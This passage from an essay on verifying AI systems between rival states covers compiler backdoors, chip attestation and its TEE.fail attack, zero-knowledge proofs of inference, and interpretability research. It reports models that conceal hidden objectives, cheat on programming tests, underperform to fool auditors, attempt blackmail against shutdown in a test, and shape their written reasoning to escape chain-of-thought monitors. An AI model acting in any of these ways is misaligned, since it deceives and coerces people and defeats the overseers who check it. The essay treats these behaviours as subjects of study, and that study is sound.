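Even so, not every aggressor will be able to hide its plans so well. Suppose an actor starts with even odds that the other side is an aggressor. Let *h* be the share of aggressors that can conceal their system's behaviour completely, and assume that inspection exposes all the others and produces no false alarms. After a clean inspection, the probability of facing an aggressor is *h*/(1 + *h*). Restraint is then justified if *h* is below one half with the mild payoffs, or below 1/22 (about 4.5 per cent) with the severe ones. If one aggressor in ten could hide, the probability would be about 9 per cent, which is low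 enough to justify restraint with the mild payoffs but not with the severe ones.

The value of *h* is not fixed by any theorem. It depends on whether the backdoor results extend to the systems that states would use, how skilled the aggressors are, and who controlled the training. Empirical audits can provide evidence on the first two, while the third is partly a matter of choice. If a rival believes that *h* is high, a peaceful developer cannot reassure it by handing over the finished weights, because a skilled aggressor's weights would look the same. The developer would have to let the rival watch or take part in the training before either side knew what the system could do.

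## How can a reader know that the code shown is the code that runs?

In a YouTube debate in August 2023, the programmer George Hotz and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about whether two superintelligent AI systems could cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma by reading each other's code. Yudkowsky thought they could. Hotz wrote the next day that he was 99 per cent sure it was impossible for two complex systems with limited time.

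Yudkowsky expects such systems to make deals with one another that exclude people. Hotz took comfort in the prospect that machines can't trust each other and so will never unite against anyone. His view resembles structural realism, with computers in place of states.

Hotz's first objection was that proof is impractical. He accepted that simple programs like FairBot can prove things about each other, but he expected advanced AI to remain inscrutable weights and could not see how such systems would do the same. His second objection was that nobody in a negotiation would want to hand over their source code.

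Yudkowsky answered the first objection by denying that the systems would stay inscrutable. He said a capable system might rewrite itself in another form, and that systems with so much to gain from cooperation would work hard to make it possible. He predicted this but gave no method. A better answer is that two parties can write a pair of programs for the purpose that are simple enough to analyse. Hotz is right about today's language models, but it doesn't follow that because programs in general can't be analysed, no practical agent can be.

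The second objection also has replies. A party can sometimes prove a fact about its code without showing the code, or it can send a small program to negotiate for it. With either reply, the other side still needs a way to know that the code it has read, or has seen a proof about, is the code that runs. Hotz's post did not raise this problem.

### A file says little about a machine

*Proof of Collusion*, an essay on how cryptography might let AI systems conspire against people, includes an example of this problem from Nisan Stiennon, who commented on the draft. Stiennon imagines being an AI that writes the program DupocBot, shows it to another AI and claims it as its own source code. The other AI checks DupocBot using valid proofs, finds it trustworthy and cooperates. But DupocBot is not making the decision, and Stiennon's AI defects.

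Program games assume that the code shown is the code that runs. Outside such games, a reader who has a file must establish that it is the code running on a machine somebody else controls.

A reader with a copy of the weights cannot confirm that the other side's machine is running them just by comparing file fingerprints. A fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short value computed from a file, and nobody knows how to construct a second file with the same one. But the other side could keep the matching file on disk and have the machine report its fingerprint while running something else.

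Even an honest owner might be wrong about what a machine runs. Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, showed why in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Programmers write source code that people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into machine instructions. The compiler also has source code, which an older copy of the compiler translated. Thompson's attack exploits this in three steps.

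1. The attacker changes the compiler so that, whenever it translates the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password of the attacker's own.
2. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would notice this. So the attacker adds a second change, which makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it translates a new copy of itself.
3. The attacker translates this version once and then deletes both changes from the source code. The source is now clean, but everybody translates it with the tampered compiler, which puts the changes back.

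Reading all the source code for both the compiler and the password program would not reveal the trick. Thompson concluded that nobody can fully trust code they did not entirely create themselves, and pointed out that an attacker could hide the same trick in the hardware.

David Wheeler later developed a defence. The defender translates the compiler's clean source with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to translate the same source again. If the original compiler has no hidden code, the final output is an exact copy of it. The defence needs a second compiler without the same flaw and a translation process that gives the same output every time.

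AI systems weaken that kind of check. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, argues that free software always relied on a reproducible relationship between source code and running program, and that large language models break it. Recreating a model would require its training code and data, settings, software tools and even hardware configuration. A reader who already has the weights can often do without these, but they matter a great deal to a reader who fears a planted backdoor and wants to check the training.

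Even if a reader establishes that one machine runs the peaceful system it has read, the owner may be running different systems on other, hidden machines. Governments have the same advantage over foreign observers when they open one base to visitors and keep another closed.

### Looking inside the machine

The most direct remedy is to send inspectors, who could attach probes to the processors, copy the contents of memory and compare them with the file. This assumes that the inspectors can reach every relevant part of the machine and that the chips are what they appear to be. The comparison also shows only what was in memory during the visit. Current systems spread a model across many chips that exchange data very quickly, so inspectors could not probe them as they might a single processor on a workbench.

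A reader who knows a chip in great detail could also use timing. The reader writes a scrambled program that takes 10 seconds to unpack and run on the genuine chip but would take 20 seconds on the fastest machine that can imitate that chip. If the correct answer arrives after 10.5 seconds, the program probably ran directly on the genuine chip. The inference fails if the owner has a faster imitation than the reader thought possible, as a rival with its own chip industry might.

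Inspectors can partly deal with hidden copies by accounting for a site's computing power. If a site has 1,000 chips and the declared system needs 600, inspectors could require the other 400 to work on puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check, leaving no chips to run a second system. But the owner might have found a way to run the declared system on 300 chips, which would free 300 for a hidden one, and the method doesn't cover sites the inspectors don't know about.

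*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) responds to such gaps by combining six layers of verification, which range from security features inside chips and separate monitoring devices to programmes for whistleblowers. A state that defeats one layer still has to defeat the others. For example, an engineer who knows about a secret data centre can expose it even if chip-based checks would miss it. Many of the technical layers do not exist yet.

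*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, proposes monitoring equipment that could be added to existing data centres. The equipment would disclose only information that both sides had agreed on beforehand, and confidential data would never leave the site, even in encrypted form. One objection to such schemes is that monitoring slows down honest and forbidden work alike, so if the slowdown is severe, everyone has a reason to move their most important work to unmonitored chips.

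### Building a replacement together

In a mailing-list message titled *trade or merge?*, the programmer and cryptographer Wei Dai (2008) suggested that two AI systems would find it much easier to check a new system while it was being built than to establish what an existing one was running. He offered this as an impression, not a result. He later built on a procedure that Tim Freeman had proposed.

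1. System A announces the program that it wants to prove it runs.
2. A and B together watch the construction of a new machine and the loading of that program.
3. A transfers everything it controls to the new machine and shuts down.

B then does the same with A watching. (They could instead transfer everything to one merged system, which needs the same technology.)

The third step is the most important because it leaves A with nothing to act with, so B no longer has to know what A was really running. B instead has to know what controls A's money, weapons and computers. This also reduces the problem of hidden copies, since a secret copy of A with no resources is fairly harmless.

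Neither side wants to transfer its resources first, but each can design its replacement to be safe if the other backs out. For example, in a Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs, both replacements could be designed to defect unless both sides have transferred their resources. If both transfer, each gets 2. If only A transfers, its replacement defects, so A gets whatever it would have got by defecting itself, and B gets at most 0. A player therefore never does worse by transferring than by withholding.

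This procedure works only if the replacements can tell whether a transfer is complete. A system that secretly kept a tenth of its weapons would look as if it had transferred everything. A factory also has to make the new machine's chips, and Thompson's argument applies to the factory too. Stiennon suggests auditing chip factories and supplying proofs about chip designs, which might work in principle but would be an enormous undertaking. States face a more basic obstacle, because no government will shut itself down and leave its army to a machine it built with a rival. The procedure suits AI systems that act for themselves, or a joint project that begins with no resources of its own.

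### Evidence from the chip

Attestation replaces the human observer with a chip. Some processors can create a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the computer's operating system cannot read or alter. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes how a distant reader can use such a chip.

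1. The reader sends the machine a fresh random number.
2. The chip computes a fingerprint of the code and settings that it loaded into the sealed area at the start.
3. It signs the fingerprint and the random number together with its secret key.
4. The reader checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, that the random number is the one it sent, and that the fingerprint matches the approved software.

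The random number prevents the owner from replaying an old report. If all the checks succeed, the reader has evidence that a genuine chip started with the approved software. The chip's fingerprint may not cover the weights, so the approved software has to check the weights' fingerprint when it loads them. The evidence covers only the launch, not what happens to the system later.

Cloud companies already sell this technology to customers who do not want the owner of the computer to see their data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) reported that the sealed area could not yet extend over several graphics processors, the chips that run most AI. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (August 2026) describes systems in which it does. These systems encrypt the links between the graphics processors, and the processors release the keys for a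 session only after the attestation succeeds. One such machine still has far fewer chips than a training run that uses thousands.

Attestation has a deeper weakness when used between rivals, because the party under suspicion has the machine in its own building. Its designers had in mind a customer who rents a computer from a respectable company, and chip makers generally don't promise protection against attacks by someone with physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix described TEE.fail, an attack that used a home-made device between processor and memory, with parts costing under $1,000. It extracted the keys that sign attestation reports, which would let an attacker forge the reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that attackers can learn secrets from a chip's power use and timing, and that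 if a cryptographic method built into the hardware becomes obsolete, only new hardware will fix it.

The reader also has to trust the manufacturer, which could choose to sign false reports or be forced to by its government. American companies design most of the relevant chips. China would have little reason to accept their signatures as proof of what an American military system runs, and the United States would have as little reason to trust signed reports from a system on Huawei's chips.

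### Proof that a model produced an output

Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need to trust the chip. They let a reader check mathematically that a statement is true without learning anything else. *zkComposer* (2026) points out that an owner needs such a proof only to keep the model's weights secret, because if the weights were public, readers could rerun the model and compare the answers.

The model's owner first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. When the model answers a question, the owner produces a proof that the committed weights, applied to that question, give that answer. Most of the model's computation is matrix multiplication, where each result is a sum of many products. A method called sumcheck lets the reader verify a sum of about a billion terms in 30 rounds. In each round, the reader sends a random number and the owner replies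 with a short formula. An owner who cheated anywhere would almost certainly give an inconsistent reply. For operations that are awkward to express as sums, the owner proves that each input-output pair appears in a table fixed in advance. In the *NanoZK* (2026) protocol, the reader also checks that the commitment is the one for the announced model, because otherwise the owner could substitute another model.

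Proving that a model ran as claimed takes much longer than checking the proof. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that the zkLLM system took 388 seconds to prove a single run of Llama 2, a model with 7 billion weights, and that checking the proof took 2.4 seconds. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) includes a table of reported computing overheads for several systems, some given as seconds of proving per fragment of text.

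| Proof system | Model | Weights | Seconds per fragment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| zkAgent | GPT-2 | 124 million | 0.30 |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | 124 million | 0.34–0.47 |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 270 million | 0.69–0.94 |
| zkLLM | not stated | 13 billion | 0.39 |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 0.019 |

Xia and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly, because the hardware, security levels and text lengths differ. The zkLLM figure, for instance, is for one pass over 2,048 fragments of existing text, which took 803 seconds in total. The last row shows a surprisingly short time per fragment, about a twentieth of zkLLM's on a model more than twice as large, but it comes from the company's own blog and has not been peer reviewed.

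If proving time grew in proportion to model size, proving one pass of a model 20 times larger than zkLLM's would take around four and a half hours, which is too slow for everyday use. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it studied offers such proofs as a product, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes even DeepProve as early-stage infrastructure. But a rival might accept a delay of several hours for proof of how a system reached a decision about troop movements. The delay would make proofs unusable only for something as urgent as missile defence.

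Proving that a trainer followed an agreed procedure is still much further from being practical. Xia and colleagues tested proofs for a light form of training, which adjusts only a small addition to a model of 3 to 13 billion weights. They report that proving one step takes two to four minutes, roughly a thousand times as long as the step itself. Training a large model from scratch takes a great many steps, each of which changes all the weights.

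Some methods take less computation but give less certainty. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* has the owner commit to every intermediate value in the run and then reveal only those along a path through the network. Committing takes about 6 milliseconds and checking about 12. A reader who looks at one path could miss a small change elsewhere, so the guarantee is statistical. An actor in the security game only needs good odds, and might be better served by many quick checks than by one perfect proof.

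Proofs of this kind could also make testing more trustworthy. One system in the survey by Xia and colleagues proves how well a committed model scores on inputs that an auditor chooses. It takes about two minutes for the main operations of a 13-billion-weight model on one short text. A rival could test a secret model this way and later check that decisions come from a model with the same commitment, which would stop the owner from submitting one model for testing and using another.

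Stiennon's objection still holds, however. The proof shows that a certain model gave a certain answer, and the reader doesn't have to trust a chip maker to accept it. But the owner can obtain a genuine answer with a valid proof and then do something else. To prevent this, the weapons themselves would have to reject any order that lacked a valid proof, and inspectors would have to examine the weapons to confirm that they did.

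### Mediators and delegates

Two parties that cannot inspect each other might write a small program together to inspect both their systems. Each party can read all of the program's source code, but neither can see its memory while it runs. The program checks both systems for forbidden features and publishes only a verdict on each. Unlike a human inspector, who would remember what he saw, it can be written to delete everything else. An article in Lawfare describes a similar demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic, based on code that the parties could inspect for themselves. The article suggests that the United States and China could verify an AI treaty this way without revealing secrets.

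The mediator reduces the problem of authenticity but does not remove it. The parties have to trust only one simple machine, which they could build together on neutral ground, as Dai proposed for whole systems. It could run on old chips that both sides understand completely. Someone must still make sure that each party gives it the real system to examine. Its verdict also depends on how well it can recognise a dangerous system, and a jointly written program would be as good at this as the best inspector either party could supply.

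A party can also keep its own system private and send a delegate, a small, easily analysed program that negotiates for it. The other side reads only the delegate. This answers both of Hotz's objections, because a short program can be simple enough for proofs and need not contain any secrets. Humans could use delegates as easily as machines could. *Agenda*, a proposal for infrastructure that would let developers trade with partly misaligned AI systems, describes a "negotiation box" where two such delegates meet. A fair deal may require an AI to reveal that it is misaligned, or developers to reveal their security measures, and the box is meant to stop either side from keeping what it learns.

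Delegates work well when they control what is at stake. If both parties put money in an account that pays out on the delegates' joint instructions, neither party has to trust the other. But a delegate that makes promises on behalf of an army can offer only its principal's word. A dishonest principal could even send a delegate that is built to keep the agreement and contains no information about the plan to break it. Reading that delegate's code more closely would not reveal the plan.

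Binding a delegate to instructions that others can audit can also make agreement harder. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, is interested in subagents whose owners bind them this way, but warns that several parties might use them to lock in incompatible demands. If two states each send a delegate that cannot accept less than 60 per cent of a disputed territory, the delegates will not reach an agreement, even though both are fully transparent.

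### The danger of being read

Hotz's reluctance to show his code closely parallels a problem in arms control. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman try to explain why rivals spend vast sums on weapons when both would be better off agreeing to have fewer. They argue that any agreement needs monitoring, but monitoring thorough enough to catch cheating may reveal enough to help an attacker. If no level of inspection is both sufficient and safe, the states keep arming, even though each would have kept the agreement. They find this trade-off in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers' competition between the world wars, and the Cold War. By their count, these three cases make up almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries.

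An inspector who counts missiles learns where they are, which is useful to an attacker, but an inspector who copies an AI system's weights has the system itself. The other side could then use the copy for its own purposes, run it millions of times to find inputs that make it fail, or bargain with it in private to find the worst offer it would accept. AI systems look much easier to read than governments because they are easy to copy and test, but that also makes inspection dangerous for their owners.

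The security game gives a rough idea of how much trust openness requires. Suppose both sides are now armed, so the actor gets 2. If it opens its system to a peaceful opponent, both sides can disarm and it gets 4. If the opponent is an aggressor, we assume the actor discovers this in time to stay armed, but the information it gave away lowers its payoff by *e*. If the probability of an aggressor is *p*, opening up is worthwhile when 2(1 − *p*) is greater than *ep*. If *e* is 2, this holds for any *p* below one half. If the lost information leads to defeat and occupation, *e* is 22 and *p* must be below 1/12. An actor that thinks war is likely therefore has reason to keep its system closed, even though opening it might have shown that the opponent was peaceful.

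The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative reached a similar view after studying five families of possible AI agreements. A state's willingness to share sensitive information depends mainly on whether it thinks the benefits justify the risk of misuse. Some AI agreements resemble past ones and would be about as easy to verify. But checking that a state follows rules for AI may require access to the data and code in its computations, which it would most like to keep secret.

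### Disclosure with conditions

A state could reveal less information, or reveal it only to a party that had committed not to exploit it. Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton study the second option in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2022). In ordinary program games, the players know everything about the situation except each other's programs. DiGiovanni and Clifton add private information, such as a state's military strength, and let a program disclose it only if the other program does what the first one requires.

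An example shows what this can achieve. States A and B dispute a territory worth 100, and war would cost each of them 10. B may be strong, with a 70 per cent chance of winning, or weak, with a 30 per cent chance, and A thinks the two equally likely. A strong B expects 70 − 10 = 60 from war, and a weak B expects 20. A can make one offer. If A offers 60, B always accepts and A keeps 40. If A offers 20, a weak B accepts, leaving A with 80, but a strong B fights and A expects 30 − 10 = 20. Offering 20 gives A an average of 50, so A chooses it over the certain 40, and war follows half the time, though neither side wanted it.

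If B could prove its strength, A would offer 60 to a strong B and avoid the war. But suppose the only convincing evidence also exposes a gap in B's defences, which would cut B's chance of winning to 40 per cent. War would then be worth only 30 to B, so an offer of 30 would be enough. A strong B therefore withholds the evidence, and A cannot tell it from a weak one.

With conditional disclosure, B's program reveals the evidence only if A's program will offer 65 to a strong B, whatever else it learns. A strong B then gets 65 instead of 60, and A keeps 35 instead of the 20 it expected from fighting. A's average over both kinds of opponent rises from 50 to 57.5. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for such games that gives conditions under which programs can reach outcomes that waste nothing, unlike this war. They also show how actual programs could implement the scheme, at least approximately,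 without a mediator.

But if A's generals can read the evidence and then overrule the program, B has revealed its weak point for nothing. Conditional disclosure therefore deals with the danger of being read only if the problem of authenticity is already solved, at least for the program that receives the secret. It might be reasonable to assume this for a small jointly built machine, but hardly for a general staff.

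B would not need A's promise if it could prove its strength without revealing the gap in its defences. A zero-knowledge proof can do that for any fact that the two sides can state exactly and connect to agreed data. For example, a state might prove which model runs its early-warning system and how that model scored on a thousand tests chosen by its rival, while keeping the weights secret. The rival would still have to worry about undetectable deviations, because ruling those out requires someone to look inside the model and know what to look for.

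## How well can an AI system's intentions be read today?

Suppose an inspector holds a copy of a rival's system, knows that the same weights run in the rival's machines, and may experiment on the copy for months. Rosato says no state ever gets this kind of access to another. Even with it, the inspector has hundreds of billions of numbers to examine and no obvious place to look for a plan of attack. Researchers have tested how much such an inspector could find, mostly by hiding something in a language model and asking people or other AI systems to find it.

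### What would count as an intention

An inspector might look for a goal that the network represents, or try to work out what the system believes and wants, or predict what it will do. The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that safety depends on knowing a system's beliefs and wants. Philosophers call these propositional attitudes because each is an attitude towards a proposition. For example, one person can believe that it will rain while another wants it to rain, and they will behave differently.

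Suppose the inspector finds that the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a network. The system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even knowing the full proposition would not be enough to identify the system's intention, since a system that represents "war has broken out" may believe it or may have it as a goal.

Chalmers also distinguishes active attitudes from dormant ones, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. He suggests that a neural network's active attitudes are in its current activity and its dormant ones are in its weights. The intentions Rosato discusses are plans about the use of force over years, so they would probably be dormant on most days. An inspector who records a system's activity while it drafts a logistics report may find nothing about war, even if the right input would activate a plan for one.

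Chalmers would like a "thought log", a running list of everything relevant that a system believes and aims at. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, then 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move wins, then the goal of making that move. Nobody can produce such a log for a large model today, and Chalmers expects the work to take decades.

The project has a precedent in philosophy. In the 1970s Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter starting from nothing could work out a person's beliefs and desires from behaviour. David Lewis gave the interpreter every physical fact about the person, but admitted that nobody would ever know so much about a real human being. Chalmers points out that somebody does know nearly that much about an AI system. An inspector of such a system is therefore close to the position Lewis imagined, while foreign ministries still have to infer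 intentions from behaviour.

Some theories of mind imply that if we could predict a system perfectly, there would be nothing else to discover about its intentions. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses two kinds of theory. Dispositionalist theories identify beliefs and desires with dispositions. Interpretationist theories hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it explains it better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact would. The paper concludes that language agents, which are systems that use a language model to plan and act, have beliefs and desires according to all the viable theories of these kinds.

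Predicting the system's conduct would also be enough for the security game, where the payoffs depend only on whether the other side arms. But the inspector can run the system in only a tiny share of the situations that matter. Identifying a goal represented in the system is valuable because it would help predict conduct in the rest, and evidence about goals can be judged by how much it improves that prediction.

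However, weights alone may not determine what a goal is about. Most philosophers who study mental content think it depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. If two rival states ran systems with identical weights and the goal of defending the homeland, each system's goal would concern a different homeland. The inspector therefore also needs to know who deployed the system and what it has been told.

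### Probes, features and translated activity

A language model keeps a long list of numbers for each fragment of text it processes, and every layer of the network reads and updates that list. Most interpretability methods work on these lists. The simplest is a probe.

1. The researcher collects inputs for which a statement is true and others for which it is false.
2. The researcher records the network's activity on all of them at a chosen layer.
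3. A simple classifier, usually a weighted sum of the recorded numbers, learns to tell the two groups apart.
4. The researcher tries the classifier on new inputs.
5. To check that the network uses this information, the researcher alters the activity and sees whether the output changes to match.

Chalmers describes a 2023 experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello. They used probes to identify from the network's activity which squares held black or white tiles. When they changed the activity for one square from black to white, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. Without this last step, they could not have ruled out that the probes had found a correlation that played no part in the network's choices.

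A probe for hostile intent is harder to build. An experimenter knows which Othello squares are black, but training a probe for aggression requires systems known to be aggressive. In practice, researchers use models instructed or trained to misbehave. Probes have detected when such models were about to misbehave, but Chalmers doubts that the method extends to goals unless the researcher has independent information about what the goals are.

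A researcher also has to choose a probe's question in advance. Sparse autoencoders avoid this by breaking activity down into parts without a preset target. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that learns to reproduce the first one's activity after passing it through a middle layer where nearly all units must stay at zero. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic applied one with 34 million units to the model Claude 3 Sonnet. Only about a hundred units were active at a time, and just under half of the 34 million seemed to have a recognisable meaning, though Claude itself interpreted them. One unit responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model kept talking about the bridge.

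The resulting dictionary has gaps. Only slightly more than half of London's 32 boroughs had units of their own. Those gaps would not matter to an arms inspector, but a missing unit for a surprise attack would. Many of the units with a recognisable meaning stand for single concepts, so Chalmers's problem with *kill* and *humans* applies to them. One unit was active when the model flattered people, which might reflect a goal of flattering them or a habit that the model does not represent as a goal.

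Other researchers trace circuits, the chains of components through which a network computes a result. A related technique shows where a network stores a fact. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues gave a model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", scrambled its activity for the tower's name, and restored the original activity piece by piece to see which pieces brought back the answer "Paris". They then edited one layer so that the model put the tower in Rome and advised visitors to fly there. But when the prompt started with Rome and asked for a tower, the edited model did not name the Eiffel Tower. Because the edit worked in only one direction, an inspector who found a peaceful commitment in this way should check whether it holds under different phrasings.

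The newest of these tools, activation oracles, are language models that take another model's activity as input and answer questions about it in ordinary words. Their answers are much easier to use than a list of active units, but the inspector then has to trust a second neural network that is no easier to understand than the first.

### Words that a model is poised to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens. This method lists the words that a model's current activity makes the model more likely to say, now or later, even if it never says them.

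For a given layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in activity would alter the activity of the final layer, both at the same point in the text and at later points. They average this over a thousand ordinary texts, which removes effects peculiar to any one of them. The average is a matrix *J*. If *h* is the activity at that layer and *W* is the model's own table for turning final activity into word scores, the lens computes

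scores = *W* · norm(*J* *h*),

where norm is the model's usual rescaling. The highest scores give a short list of words, and these are often ones that appear in neither the text the model has read nor its answer.

Gurnee and colleagues used the lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a well-known test in which the model works as an email assistant at a fictional company. The model discovers that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down that day. Before the model had written anything, the lens listed *leverage* as the model read about the affair, and *survival* and *shutdown* as it read the announcement of the shutdown. The words *fake* and *fictional* had also appeared early on.

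The researchers then removed the directions in the model's activity that corresponded to 28 words and word fragments of this second kind, such as *fake*, *scenario* and *simulation*. They ran six versions of the test 30 times each, with and without the removal.

| | Unaltered model | With test-related directions removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Says in its reasoning that this is a test** | 71% | 3% |
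| **Attempts blackmail** | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

The absence of blackmail in the first 180 runs would have made a true rate above about 1.7 per cent unlikely if those runs had been a fair sample of the model's conduct. The altered model attempted blackmail in 7 per cent of runs, so the earlier absence came partly from the model recognising the test. The altered model still refused in the great majority of runs, usually on ethical grounds. Removing parts of a network's activity might also cause conduct that the intact network would never show, so we can't infer from the 7 per cent what Sonnet would do in a real company.

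Gurnee and colleagues also tried the lens on a model that Samuel Marks and colleagues had trained in 2025 to have a hidden objective. Developers often train language models with a second model that scores their answers. Marks and colleagues trained theirs to believe that such scoring models have odd biases, such as favouring recipes with chocolate, and to exploit those biases while concealing this. At the start of its answers, *reward* and *bias* appeared among the lens's top 25 words, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word ever appeared for a comparison model trained without the objective. An older method, the logit lens, found neither word in the same activity.

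A second test model had learned to cheat on programming tasks. The researchers gave it 40 ordinary programming requests and counted words such as *fake*, *trick* and *secretly* near the top of the lens's list. These words appeared often for the cheating model and almost never for a comparison model. But they already appeared at an earlier stage of training, when the model had read documents about cheating but had not yet received any reward for cheating. They may therefore reflect how much the model had read about deception as well as any intention to deceive, and the lens cannot easily separate the two.

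In both cases the researchers knew which words to count. An inspector of a foreign system would have to notice *reward* in a list made up mostly of words like *assistant* and *chat*, and then guess what it meant. Gurnee and colleagues also don't claim that the lens can read all strategic thinking, and they suggest that it might miss well-practised misbehaviour. An aggressor with enough time could train its system until the misbehaviour was well practised.

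A more encouraging result for inspectors is that Sonnet could not suppress a concept on request, at least on the prompts tested. The researchers asked it to copy a sentence while not thinking about a named thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Across 40 concepts, the forbidden one reached the lens's top five words in nearly every trial.

### Searching for a hidden objective

Marks and colleagues had built their chocolate-loving model for an auditing game, in which four teams of researchers with differing access to the model tried to find out what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them succeeded. In another exercise the same year, some models deliberately underperformed on tests, and auditors who could only question the models could not tell which ones.

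These games are expensive, and a team can play each only once because afterwards it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI investigator and gave it 56 models to examine. They made each model by training Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights, to show one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours were harmless, such as growing more excitable as a conversation went on. One was a secret loyalty to Russia, whose interests the model subtly favoured in discussions of policy.

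For each behaviour, the researchers trained four models, two on sample conversations and two on documents describing a model with that behaviour. The models readily admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them to conceal it, using a mild method for half and a more effective one for the rest.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat with its target, and in most conditions it had one other tool. After a fixed amount of work, it had to name ten possible hidden behaviours, and succeeded if any was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every combination of target and tool. The table shows some of the results.

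| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside any conversation. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message, and in prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the model's reply. The helper is a second AI model that tries each of these three methods on many different prompts. Without it, they did no better than plain chat. Petri is an automated auditor that acts out long scenarios with the target. Honesty steering changes the model's activity by adding a pattern that researchers derived from comparing honest and dishonest answers.

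Five tools that looked inside the network, including sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, helped less than the best tools, which did not look inside it. On the models that were easiest to audit, the five raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On those that had received the more effective training in secrecy, the investigator did slightly worse with them than with chat alone. This result will disappoint anyone who expected access to the weights to give direct knowledge of a system's aims.

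The successful tools still depend on access that no diplomat has. In user sampling, an investigator makes the model write the user's side of a conversation, but a diplomat cannot make a foreign government improvise the other side of a negotiation to see what it has been preparing for. User sampling exposed a model that praised everything Anthropic's researchers did but treated other people normally. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the investigator knew where to look. The investigator found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs with this method, but had rarely found it by chatting with the model.

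Internal tools sometimes helped a great deal. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a specific law came up, and by chat alone the investigator found this in one run out of 16. A sparse autoencoder raised that to eight and an activation oracle to 14. (This was also one of twelve models on which the researchers had developed their tools, so the figures may flatter the tools a little.)

The investigator often failed to use evidence it had. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles. Honesty steering did harm because steered models often confessed to faults they did not have, which misled the investigator. A more capable investigator would probably waste less evidence, and AI models have become much more capable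 since Haiku 4.5, so the results are a poor guide to the best audit possible today.

### Reading written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This looks like the thought log Chalmers wants, already translated into English, but he warns that it can leave out important steps or be false. A 2023 study by Miles Turpin and colleagues found that models often misstated why they had given an answer.

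Written reasoning has nonetheless been one of the best ways to catch models misbehaving, and developers measure how well it works, a property they call monitorability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, describes the usual test. Researchers might slip a hint into a problem and ask a second model, the monitor, whether the hint changed the first model's answer. They then compare the monitor's verdict with what happened.

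A monitor that could read only a model's reasoning did worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because Astra writes less reasoning and sometimes none. Most of the gap, but not all, disappeared when Astra's reasoning was long. When researchers inserted a patient's opinion into one set of health questions, Astra's answers shifted in response, but in its reasoning it gave what looked like independent grounds for them.

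Astra is also better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI told several models to follow arbitrary rules as they reasoned, such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters. Among chains of thought of similar, moderate length, Astra followed the rule 60.9 per cent of the time, Sol 16.1 per cent, and the earlier GPT-5.5 1.7 per cent. In one example, OpenAI asked Astra a history question and told it not to reason about it. Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and then gave the correct answer, so the text did not show how it reached that answer.

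Astra sometimes escaped the monitors when OpenAI instructed it to avoid detection, but OpenAI saw no sign that it could hide reasoning that a task required inside unrelated text. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) emphasises that these findings come mostly from tests that told the model to evade, and that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. It also concludes that auditors need methods beyond the chain of thought.

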